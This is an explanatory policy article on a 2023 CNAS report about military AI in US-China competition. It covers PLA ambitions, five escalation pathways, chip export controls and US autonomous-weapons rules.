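# The 2023 CNAS report on US–China competition and military AI

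## The 2023 report and its account of China's military AI

In July 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank specializing in national security and defense policy, published a report on how the United States can manage the dangers that military artificial intelligence adds to its rivalry with China. Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, both then in CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program, wrote it with Noah Greene, a research assistant on the center's AI safety project. (Stokes later co-wrote a different CNAS report, *Averting AI Armageddon*, on AI and nuclear weapons.)

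CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) has four parts. The first covers how China's leaders see AI's role in the economy and in the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The second traces five "pathways" by which military uses of AI could raise the risk of war. The third evaluates Washington's possible responses, and the fourth makes nine recommendations. Much of the report depends on the first part, because if the PLA cannot get AI to work, a good deal of the danger from China remains hypothetical.

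Stokes and Sullivan wrote for policymakers and scholars in the United States and allied countries, so they did not analyze America's own approach in depth and instead referred readers to two books. That choice is reasonable, but it means the report examines only one side of the competition in depth.

The report defines "strategic risks" as "increased risks of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war" between the United States and China. A fight between warships therefore counts as a strategic risk even if nobody expects it to go nuclear. The wording comes from the White House's *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (2021), in which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin named reducing these risks as a shared goal. Many analysts in this area write about "strategic stability" instead, but Stokes and Sullivan avoided that term because it has many competing definitions, some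 of which cover only parts of the nuclear balance.

"Military AI" is just as broad. It covers AI systems for a range of military applications, from software that schedules engine repairs to drones that pick their own targets. A claim that China is making progress in military AI can therefore be true even if the only progress is in warehouse software, which matters when interpreting the later evidence.

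On February 1, 2024, Stokes testified in detail about the Chinese side before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He told the commissioners that his testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), was partly adapted from the report and that the policy views were his alone. The following account of China's plans and obstacles is therefore his, and his co-authors may not agree with every detail.

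### What the PLA wants from AI

Chinese planners divide military modernization into three stages. Mechanization means fielding modern ships, aircraft and other equipment. Informatization means linking that equipment to networks, such as satellite navigation. Intelligentization, the newest stage, means building AI and other emerging technologies, including quantum computing and big data, into the whole force. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the research organization RAND, that the third stage follows from the other two because a military with many modern weapons that all produce data needs AI to manage the data and to automate some of the weapons.

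In 2020 the Communist Party set a goal for 2027 of speeding up the "integrated development" of all three stages, which Stokes reads as a decision to work on them simultaneously instead of one after another. Xi Jinping, the party's leader, also wants the PLA to "basically complete" its modernization by 2035 and to be a "world-class" military by midcentury. None of these goals includes a measurable threshold for AI, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the PLA is on schedule.

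AI matters to the PLA because of how its theorists expect to fight. They describe modern war as a confrontation between systems of weapons, won by "systems destruction." The American military draws its strength from networks, and each link is a potential target. China would not have to sink every ship if it could cut the satellite links that provide targeting data or the supply lines that keep the ships at sea. The PLA calls its working version of this idea "multidomain precision warfare." Chinese planners want to use AI to find the weak links as they shift during a battle, which takes more sensing and calculation than human staffs can manage in time.

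Private companies hold much of the relevant technology. Through a policy called military-civil fusion, Chinese authorities try to bring selected civilian advances into the armed forces, including some from research with foreign partners. In 2024 Stokes called the policy's real scope ambiguous, but contract data have since made it somewhat clearer. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contracts from 2023 and 2024. The older state defense firms still lead, but newer vendors and research institutions appear to play an important role.

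In another CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found that the PLA publishes many requests openly to reach companies that have never worked with it. Yet for many of those requests, the PLA requires bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out the youngest firms. The rule has exceptions. For example, the PLA has asked for models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023.

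### What could hold it back

The 2023 CNAS report does not treat China's plans as a forecast, and in his testimony Stokes gave four kinds of reasons why the PLA might fall short of them or achieve them late.

One obstacle is the technology. In earlier stages, China could imitate or steal what the United States and Russia had already built. Intelligentization requires the PLA to pioneer weapons and ways of using them that nobody has yet made work, and US export controls may keep it from running AI at scale. Probasco and colleagues later found PLA requests for advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, and for language models that Chinese developers had trained on American hardware. This suggests that the PLA still values American chips and can get some of their benefit through models trained on them. The requests don't show whether it obtained the chips.

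People and institutions are another problem. The PLA lacks staff who can operate AI systems, its services guard their own programs, and corruption has reportedly reached parts of the nuclear missile force. Stokes singled out the Strategic Support Force, a service created in 2015 for space, cyber and electromagnetic warfare, which seemed to hold most of the PLA's money and authority for AI and might not want to share. In April 2024, less than three months after the testimony, China dissolved the force and set up an Information Support Force to run the military's networks, as Wang and colleagues recount. The services may well still be reluctant to share, since a reorganization does not by itself make one service trust another's software.

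Money could also run short. Ships and aircraft that China bought in large numbers are aging together, so their upkeep will get more expensive, and a weak economy would leave less for AI. A shortage seems less of a threat to software projects than to new aircraft, because most of the requests in the CSET study carried small budgets, but scaling up whatever works would cost far more.

The fourth obstacle, political control, might instead encourage the PLA to adopt AI. The Communist Party puts control of the army above its other aims, and political commissars serve throughout the PLA to maintain it. Advanced AI models are hard to predict and explain, even for specialists, so commanders may refuse to rely on a system whose actions they cannot answer for. But leaders who doubt their officers may prefer a machine they can program. Stokes said it was not yet clear which effect would be stronger.

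Evidence since then supports the second impulse, within limits. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA wants decision-support systems, which gather information and propose courses of action, partly because it lacks trust in its officers' judgment. The PLA uses the term "five incapables" for officers who struggle to assess a situation, grasp their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues searched for PLA articles devoted to "politically reliable" AI and found none, though China's civilian departments have been regulating what AI may generate. They suggest that the PLA may assume its systems will be loyal.

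All of this concerns competence, but the party fears disloyalty more. A tool that advises a weak officer leaves a person in charge and gives superiors something to check the officer against. The party could easily buy such tools and still refuse to let a machine fire a missile.

### What the PLA is asking for, and what it has

Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to select these from a larger set, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals. Their study focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

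The PLA asked for a wide range of software, including tools to fuse data from different sensors, recognize submarines from sonar, track satellites, forecast political unrest from news and social media, and produce and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Contractors often had only three to six months to deliver. The short deadlines and small budgets suggest experiments and prototypes, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

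A purchase request is good evidence of what a buyer wants, but it does not show that anyone delivered the product, that it worked, or that a unit now uses it. The CSET authors say so plainly. Outside readers also cannot check the quotations, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite individual requests.

Wang and colleagues at RAND reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025, drawing on 16 journals that PLA-affiliated scientists run or often publish in. Most of the research concerned the "kill chain," the sequence from finding a target to striking it. It covered detecting targets, combining information across land, sea, air and space, coordinating groups of drones, and moving data between them. Logistics was the second most common topic.

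The paper's most useful finding is the gap between logistics and combat. The RAND team found reports from several regions that PLA units were already using AI to manage warehouses. It found only conceptual discussion of faster battlefield decisions and teams of cooperating machines in PLA publications, with no concrete applications or published results. This fits Stokes's prediction that AI would reach maintenance and logistics relatively early because the military task resembles the commercial one. It also fits the report's general forecast, which CNAS (2023) highlighted when announcing the report, that changes would be "incremental and narrow" at first and that some might be revolutionary later.

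The RAND method has its own weaknesses. The team could read only an abstract or summary of many articles and had no good way to rank the articles by importance, and journals may be a poor guide to what soldiers do. The PLA is also probably more secretive about combat than about logistics, since a military has less reason to hide a smart warehouse than a new way of choosing targets. Some of the difference between the two areas may therefore reflect what the PLA lets people see.

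### What Chinese experts doubt

Some PLA writers have doubts about military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from CSET, examines 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics. Many of these experts believed that AI gave China a chance to catch or pass the United States, but many also thought the PLA was still behind. They worried about poor military data, weak high-end sensors, lax testing, and networks that might fail in intense combat. Several of these concerns bear directly on systems warfare, which depends on reliable data and networks. CSET also reports misgivings about using untrustworthy AI at all, since it might hit friendly forces, kill civilians or widen a war.

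The PLA's official newspaper contains the same mixture. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), a study by a Japanese army colonel, covers the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* printed in 2023. Intelligentization was the subject of 132 of them, and military decision-making was the most common of the main uses, with 40 articles. Some writers expected AI eventually to dominate decisions from planning through combat. Others pointed out that battlefield data are poorly suited to machine learning because they arrive unlabeled, incomplete and full of enemy deception. Takagi concludes that the PLA understands the dangers well but is betting on AI anyway, in the hope that new forms of warfare will make old problems irrelevant. In one argument he found, those problems are compared to the horse manure of early twentieth-century London,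 which stopped mattering once cars replaced horses.

The RAND review, which covers the most recent articles, found that some complaints have lasted, including scarce data and officers who know too little about AI. It also found newer worries about hidden backdoors and "information cocoons," in which commanders see only the options their software shows them. The earlier Chinese authors discussed escalation, but Wang and colleagues found that their sources paid it little attention. The RAND sample leans heavily on engineering journals, where one would not expect much discussion of escalation, so I would not take this as proof that the PLA has stopped worrying about it. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the lack of attention reflects indifference, secrecy or a division of labor with civilian scholars.

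### Does any PLA weapon have real autonomy?

In his testimony, Stokes said of the PLA's lethal weapons that "none of it appears to have meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI." *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) carried the same quotation in July. Stokes distinguished autonomy from the absence of a crew. A drone with nobody aboard may still depend on a remote pilot for every move, while a machine at the far end of the scale navigates, chooses a target and fires with no human control. Stokes did not say where on that scale "meaningful" autonomy begins, so whether the PLA's weapons now have it depends on where the line is drawn.

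China has made some progress since the 2023 report. Wang and colleagues cite a January 2026 broadcast on Chinese state television about tests at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution. According to the broadcast, one operator can control more than 200 drones that fly in formation and divide up tasks such as reconnaissance of several targets. Other footage shows the GJ-11 drone working with a crewed J-20 fighter. In September 2025, the PLA included "unmanned intelligent" forces in its military parade in Beijing.

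Stokes's judgment still holds on the public evidence if meaningful autonomy requires a weapon in service that selects and attacks targets by itself. None of these cases shows one, because the swarm was a test, the tasks described were reconnaissance, and a parade displays vehicles but not their software. If meaningful autonomy only requires machines to divide work among themselves under one person's supervision, the judgment is out of date as a guide to what PLA researchers can demonstrate, since one person cannot steer 200 aircraft by hand.

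Open sources will add little more on this question. Satellites can count drones, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look the same in the images, and a software update could turn the first into the second. The CSET study mostly left requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, so its 9,000 documents contain little evidence on this point. All of these studies omit classified programs, and state television has a strong incentive to show the flights that went well. Test results, failure rates and some count of the units that routinely use these systems would help most, but the PLA publishes very little of this information.

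## Five ways military AI could raise the risk of war

The 2023 CNAS report names five pathways by which military AI could lead to conflict between the United States and China. They involve the military balance, decision-making and information, uncrewed autonomous systems, ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, or finding and watching an adversary's forces), and C3 (command, control and communications, or how commanders direct their own forces). Stokes listed nearly the same pathways in his testimony and added nuclear weapons as a separate risk. No pathway requires a machine to start a war by itself, and leaders still decide how to respond even when a machine malfunctions.

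### Many small gains

Stokes thought the overall military balance was perhaps the most likely source of risk, although nobody can measure it precisely or attribute a shift in it to AI alone. Maintenance software that predicts engine failures keeps more aircraft ready to fly, and better logistics and training get more out of them, so the PLA gains more military power for each renminbi. In combat, a drone that flies beside a crewed fighter adds to what the pilot could do alone, though Stokes expected a complete change in air combat to require fully autonomous aircraft, which are free of the human body's limits. If these gains together tipped the balance toward Beijing, the risk of conflict could rise.

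There is some evidence for the early links, since PLA units already use AI in warehouses, but the later ones are much less certain. The United States can adopt the same maintenance software, so AI shifts the balance only if the PLA gains more from it in areas that would decide a war. China's leaders would then have to notice the shift and think it large enough to justify the economic damage and nuclear danger of fighting.

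They could also misjudge the military balance. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study by the research organization CNA for the State Department, point out that outsiders can count tanks more easily than they can judge how well an AI system performs. A government might overrate its own AI, start a war and lose. The study concerns nuclear forces, but the reasoning applies equally to conventional ones, and this could happen even if China had no real advantage.

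### Less time and worse information

AI could affect leaders' decisions by leaving them less time, giving them bad information, or tempting an adversary to manipulate their deliberations on a large scale. Stokes left discussion of the third to a fellow witness. False reports, including fabricated videos of leaders, could confuse officials or inflame the public until compromise becomes difficult.

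In the CNA study's example of time pressure, a leader hears that one nuclear base is under attack and believes that the enemy's AI-enabled weapons could disarm the country within minutes. The leader might order a nuclear response before learning whether the attack extends beyond that base. Each military has good reasons to speed up, because the faster side gains an advantage, but if they all do, every leader has less time to decide. Some American analysts already recommend moving faster. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes smaller command staffs that use AI to cut decision times from days to minutes.

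Bad information can come from ordinary faults. If a headquarters loses contact with several early-warning sensors, the cause may be an attack or a broken cable, and an AI system could pick the wrong one. Developers don't have a large set of data from real nuclear attacks to train such a system on, so they have to use simulated attacks. A leader might also ask whether an attack is "likely," and the system might answer yes because it puts the probability just above 50 percent, while the leader takes "likely" to mean something much closer to certain.

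People may then trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes experiments on this problem in a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review* (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). Participants monitored a system either alone or with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. The experiments are good evidence that operators make this mistake, but weaker evidence that a president with a room full of advisers would.

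AI could also give leaders more time. A long-range missile takes roughly 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China, and carrying out an order to respond takes 5 to 15 of those minutes. Faster detection and faster transmission of orders would both leave leaders more time to think. McDonnell and colleagues recount that in 1962, at least 36 hours passed between an American spy plane photographing Soviet forces in Cuba and senior officials hearing about it. The benefit of AI here depends on whether leaders can use the time it saves or must act sooner because the enemy is also moving faster.

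### Uncrewed systems and three kinds of escalation

Uncrewed autonomous systems could escalate a conflict in three ways. A leader might escalate deliberately, perhaps by sending drones where sending sailors would seem too dangerous, or because the drones are more capable. One side might escalate inadvertently, by doing something that the other unexpectedly sees as provocative. Or a system might cause escalation by accident, if it malfunctions or makes an error. Better testing could prevent some accidents, but not deliberate escalation.

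The first two kinds do not need much AI. A remotely piloted drone already keeps its crew out of danger and can provoke a rival. More autonomy could still make misunderstandings worse. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that using increasingly autonomous ships to deceive an enemy, while technically possible, could be destabilizing in crowded places such as the South China Sea.

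The absence of a crew may also make escalation less likely. Sinking a drone kills nobody, so its owner can more easily decide not to retaliate. Incidents might become more common but individually less dangerous, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. Leaders may also be cautious about using autonomous weapons. An assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center estimated that the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defense were at least five years from fielding, and that American policymakers would probably limit their use against a Chinese blockade because of the risk of escalation.

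The evidence is strongest for accidents. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at CNAS, collected some of it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021). From 2006 to 2020, accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the force. Militaries also cut corners on testing. During development, the V-22 Osprey aircraft program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The Osprey did not involve AI, but a military that skips tests on an aircraft could also skip them on software. In 2024, India deployed an AI-powered air-defense system before it had fully written down the procedures for using it, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*.

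### Surveillance and hidden nuclear forces

AI is well suited to intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) because it can find patterns in far more data than human analysts could read. It could also support new surveillance systems, such as some balloons, in areas where states have agreed on few rules. One country might then see another's routine intelligence collection as a provocation.

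The most serious possibility, which Stokes discussed under a separate heading, involves nuclear forces. Nuclear-armed states deter attack partly by keeping a "second strike," meaning weapons that could survive an enemy's attack and retaliate. They put some missiles on moving trucks and others in hidden submarines, which are hard for an adversary to find and destroy. AI could weaken that protection by combining data from satellites, drones and undersea sensors to track the trucks and submarines. A country that expected to lose its second strike might fire first in a crisis, launch on warning alone, or let local commanders decide when to launch.

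In 2024 Stokes called this kind of tracking "still only theoretical," though possibly feasible in the medium term, especially alongside other new technologies such as quantum sensors. Horowitz explains why it is so hard. The attacker has to track every truck at once across a large country, send the locations to its weapons and hit the trucks before they move, while the defender tries to hide them. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and cannot communicate easily. Even watching the narrow passages that Chinese submarines must use would take many sensors and better batteries.

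The odds also favor a defender with many launchers. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker has only about a 0.5 percent chance (0.9^50) of destroying all 50, and on average five survive. Even at 99 percent per launcher, the attacker has roughly a 40 percent chance of missing at least one, and one surviving launcher could destroy a city.

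But fear of tracking can do harm before the tracking works. Chinese experts worry that American AI could undermine their deterrent, and Stokes suggested that this may be one of several reasons China is building more nuclear weapons. AI could also help the side that is hiding. McDonnell and colleagues mention decoys, better concealment and interference with an enemy's signals intelligence. Nobody has yet shown whether AI would help the searching side or the hiding side more.

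### Command networks and "use or lose"

Stokes expected the PLA to apply AI to command, control and communications (C3) at three levels of difficulty. The easiest is counter-C3, or disrupting an enemy's command networks, because AI for cyber operations is already fairly mature. Directing the PLA's own drones, artillery and battle plans is harder. Advising on strategic or political decisions is the hardest, and he expected Beijing to hesitate there because the technology is immature and the party wants tight control.

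Better C3 and better counter-C3 together create what Stokes called "use or lose" pressure. If one side can plan and strike faster while cutting the other's communications, commanders on the weaker side may expect to lose contact with their forces soon. This gives them a reason to use those forces while orders can still get through. Their opponents can guess this and so have a reason to attack even earlier.

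Shared networks make the problem worse. In their introduction to the roundtable, Trinkunas and Lin (2026, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*) note that the same satellites and communications systems often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack meant to blind an enemy's ships could look like the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons and lead to inadvertent nuclear escalation.

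Real cases support only the first part of this chain. The US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 operation against Iranian nuclear facilities and in Venezuela in January 2026. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so we can't tell from these cases how a nuclear power would react. AI may also reduce the pressure on leaders to act quickly by making them more confident that they can still reach their forces later. It could do this by spotting intrusions quickly or by switching messages to commercial and allied satellites when others fail.

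### A collision at sea

Suppose an American autonomous ship collides with a Chinese one at night during a standoff over Taiwan, and the Chinese ship sinks. Both governments have already chosen to send autonomous ships into the same waters, and the software on at least one ship has failed. Four more things must happen before the collision becomes a conflict.

Beijing must first conclude that the Americans did it on purpose. Horowitz observes that outsiders cannot directly see how autonomous a system is, and that it is hard to show others that a software failure was an accident. If either navy had been using these ships for deception, an honest explanation would be even less convincing.

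For the collision to escalate, Chinese leaders would then have to respond with force before anyone had investigated. An AI system trained on peacetime traffic might wrongly classify the collision as an attack, and a fast-moving crisis would leave little time to check. But no sailors would have died, so the leaders would have more room to wait than after losing a crewed ship.

For the crisis to escalate, their response must also be something Washington will not ignore. Washington might tolerate the loss of an uncrewed ship, but jamming the satellite links that control American drones is riskier, particularly if those links also serve nuclear forces. Finally, Washington must hit back instead of looking for a way out. Use-or-lose pressure matters most at this point. Better surveillance might add to it by showing each side that the other is dispersing its forces, which could be a precaution or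 preparation for an attack. Leaders who think the military balance favors them have less reason to stop at any stage.

In an invented example, if each of the four steps had a 50 percent chance of following the one before, about 6 percent of such collisions would lead to conflict. If AI raised the chance of a misreading to 75 percent, that share would rise to about 9 percent. If the lack of casualties also halved the chance of a forceful response, it would fall below 5 percent. Each collision would then be less likely to lead to conflict than in the first case, although navies with many autonomous ships might have more collisions.

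### Is this an arms race?

Scharre argues that competition in military AI is not an arms race, at least on the usual definition. He uses a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 described an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rivals. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, normal, and counted growth above 10 percent as an arms race. Scharre cites an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on AI-related defense research in fiscal 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its defense budget.

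More recently, the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) reported that global military spending on AI doubled from an estimated $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. That growth looks more like a race, but Wallace's test concerns total military spending, and $9.2 billion worldwide is too little to change that total much. Neither figure covers the years since 2023, so they don't show whether the label fits now.

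Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma," in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. He warns that militaries may keep automating to match each other's speed until people can no longer control the fighting. In financial markets, high-speed automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes, and regulators now halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can halt a battle. He also warns that militaries may put unsafe systems into service because they fear that a rival will get there first. Talk of an "arms race" can encourage that fear. The five pathways do not depend on whether there is an arms race, since even a cheap program can cause an accident if nobody tested it properly.

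### Does AI make conflict more likely overall?

CNAS concluded in 2023 that military AI "will likely" deepen the rivalry and increase strategic risks. Scharre's security dilemma is a good reason to expect a deeper rivalry. The claim about strategic risks is harder to support, because each pathway only describes something that could happen. To get from "could" to "will likely," one needs four premises:

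1. Both militaries will use AI widely enough for it to matter in a crisis.
2. This will cause the problems that the pathways describe, such as rushed decisions, accidents and threats to command networks.
3. Those problems will make leaders more likely to use force.
4. AI's stabilizing effects will not cancel out the added danger.

The first premise probably holds for software, at least on the American side. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran, while AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat." The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also describes a growing role for AI in analysis and decision support, and expects wider adoption to be harder in physical autonomous systems. The PLA's actual use of AI is less clear.

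The evidence partly supports the second premise. Automation bias, military accidents and skipped tests are real, but reliable tracking of a rival's nuclear forces is still a projection.

The argument for the third risk rests mostly on reasoning, and the historical evidence is ambiguous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a bear at a base in Minnesota set off alarms across the region, and the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin was the one that signalled war. An officer there realized the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. Neither case involved modern AI. Both are evidence that a technical failure need not lead to war, but they ended safely only because someone doubted the warning, and automation bias could make such doubt rarer.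 The war in Ukraine, with its drones, cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles, has not led to nuclear use either. Trinkunas and Lin think it is too early to draw a lesson from that. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so the war there is a poor model for one between the United States and China.

The fourth premise is the weakest. McDonnell and colleagues found four ways in which AI could reduce nuclear risk. It could give leaders more time and make nuclear forces harder to destroy. It could also make the weapons safer and more secure, for example by spotting faulty parts or unusual activity at a storage site. Finally, it could help calm a crisis by warning that a routine missile test would cross a rival's red line or by suggesting less violent options. They also listed a larger number of dangers, and five uses, such as missile defense, that could either raise or lower the risk. They declined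 to say whether the overall effect would be good or bad. The lists of benefits and dangers both came from existing literature and two day-long expert workshops, so the benefits are as hypothetical as the dangers.

Horowitz also finds logical arguments on both sides and too little evidence to choose between them. He thinks the answer will change over time. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much. Later, often after accidents, they trust it too little, and with experience their trust comes to match what it can do. The danger is greatest in the first stage. He also expects states that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer risks with nuclear AI. A larger arsenal may make China's leaders more confident, and so more cautious, but Horowitz, like Stokes, thinks distrust of their own soldiers could push them toward machines.

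Trinkunas and Lin describe the roundtable's contributors as "collectively pessimistic in the short to medium term." This is expert judgment rather than measurement, but it supports the CNAS forecast for the next several years, while militaries are still learning what their AI can do. It gives much less support to a claim that military AI will always make war more likely.

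## Measures Washington can take without China's agreement

The 2023 CNAS report sorts Washington's possible responses into three categories. The United States can limit China's military AI while advancing its own, manage its own military AI responsibly whatever Beijing does, or pursue diplomacy with China and other countries. CNAS noted that Washington had already acted in all three.

The United States can carry out five of the report's nine recommendations without China's consent. They concern American capabilities, norms of responsible use, work with allies and international bodies, intelligence, and limits on China's AI. Stokes gave reasons for most of them in his 2024 testimony.

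### Restricting China's access to chips

CNAS wanted "bold action" against China's military and repressive uses of AI, but narrow enough to avoid "self-defeating steps." The main tool is export controls on chips. Advanced AI needs many specialized chips, and American companies design the best ones, so a country that cannot get them has to train smaller models or run fewer copies. Repression matters here partly because it contributes to military AI. Stokes thought the image-recognition software and data from China's domestic surveillance probably help the PLA's surveillance systems.

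The Commerce Department began its current controls in October 2022 and has expanded them unevenly since, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025, just before Joe Biden left office, the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

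Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires exporters to get a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when it came out in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The rule counts linked data centers together, which makes it harder to get around the limit by spreading chips over several sites.

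The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the department fears that buyers will pass chips on. Many American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, so there is no evidence yet of how well the rule works.

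### What "narrow" can mean

A narrow export control could cover only buyers with ties to the PLA. That would spare most Chinese businesses, but it would be easy to evade because, as Stokes pointed out, most AI innovation is commercial. A civilian company could train a model on American chips, and the PLA could then adopt the model, as it has asked to do with DeepSeek's. Another could cover only the most powerful chips, whoever the Chinese buyer is. That would be harder to evade but would treat every Chinese AI company as a possible military supplier.

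The November rule mostly takes the second approach. It doesn't cover small-scale renting or commercial recommender systems, which pick the videos or products to show people. Otherwise it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have links to the military. Its supporters also describe a broad aim. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar praised the rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race."

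The rule may have little effect on the PLA's ordinary projects. Many of the requests in the CSET study were for small, quick software jobs, which probably need far fewer than 760 advanced chips. The rule is more likely to affect the PLA indirectly, by slowing the development of general-purpose models that its contractors adapt, and this would affect civilian companies first.

Stokes judged controls by whether they are coordinated with allies and take account of technology and markets. The rule's extension to five more countries is the part most likely to fail that test. If buyers there turn to Chinese suppliers to avoid the paperwork, American companies will lose sales and Washington will lose some leverage.

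Besides chips, AI depends on algorithms and data, which Stokes wanted to protect better against Chinese espionage. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed in June, directs agencies to help AI companies guard against theft, including "malicious distillation attacks." In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chip controls cannot prevent this, since the developer needs only access to those outputs and enough computing power to train on them.

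### Building American military AI

The main reason to build American capabilities is deterrence. If the United States stays ahead, Chinese leaders have less reason to think they could win a war. Stokes saw several obstacles at home, including a slow purchasing system and military services reluctant to change. He wanted the Pentagon, in some cases, to spend less on mature weapons and more on future ones, because it has to deter China in 5 to 15 years as well as today.

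When he testified, one of the main efforts was Replicator, a program the Pentagon announced in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. NSPM-11 goes much further, ordering agencies to buy the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors, plan for more computing power, and set up a test range for national security AI. Its stated goal is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries."

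Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. That fairly describes the order's emphasis, although the order also calls for standard testing methods within 120 days and for research on making AI reliable and controllable. Those provisions matter for the accident pathway, but their value will depend on whether commanders wait for the results before deploying AI.

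The Pentagon also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. The internal memo, dated November 30, gives the Pentagon until January 7 to send Trump its choice of commander and until October 1, 2027 to start operating the command.

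Part of the planned command's mission is "winning the cost exchange," which means using drones that cost less than what the enemy must spend to stop them or replace what they destroy. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command is still only a plan and will not add to deterrence until it has working forces.

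### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

Norms of responsible use start with a country's own rules. The American rules are in *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before fielding.

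Critics think the directive gives officials too much discretion. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that the directive never explains what level of judgment is "appropriate," and that officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need." Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's defenses against incoming missiles have to react faster than a person can, while a drone hunting for trucks in a town does not. But an urgent need is most likely to arise in a crisis with China, when an untested weapon would be most dangerous.

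The definition also leaves out much of what militaries now do with AI. Software that finds targets and recommends them to an officer is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if the officer approves nearly everything it suggests. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software, from detection to attack, as a weapon system. The rules for weapons would then cover automation bias.

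NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update, so the 2023 text seems to remain the current public policy. Congress may also add rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes provisions that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The provisions emphasize human judgment and responsibility but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

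### The Political Declaration

The United States has tried to spread such norms abroad mainly through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Biden administration released it in February 2023 at the end of an international summit on military AI (Perry World House, *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security*, 2026) and issued a revised version that November.

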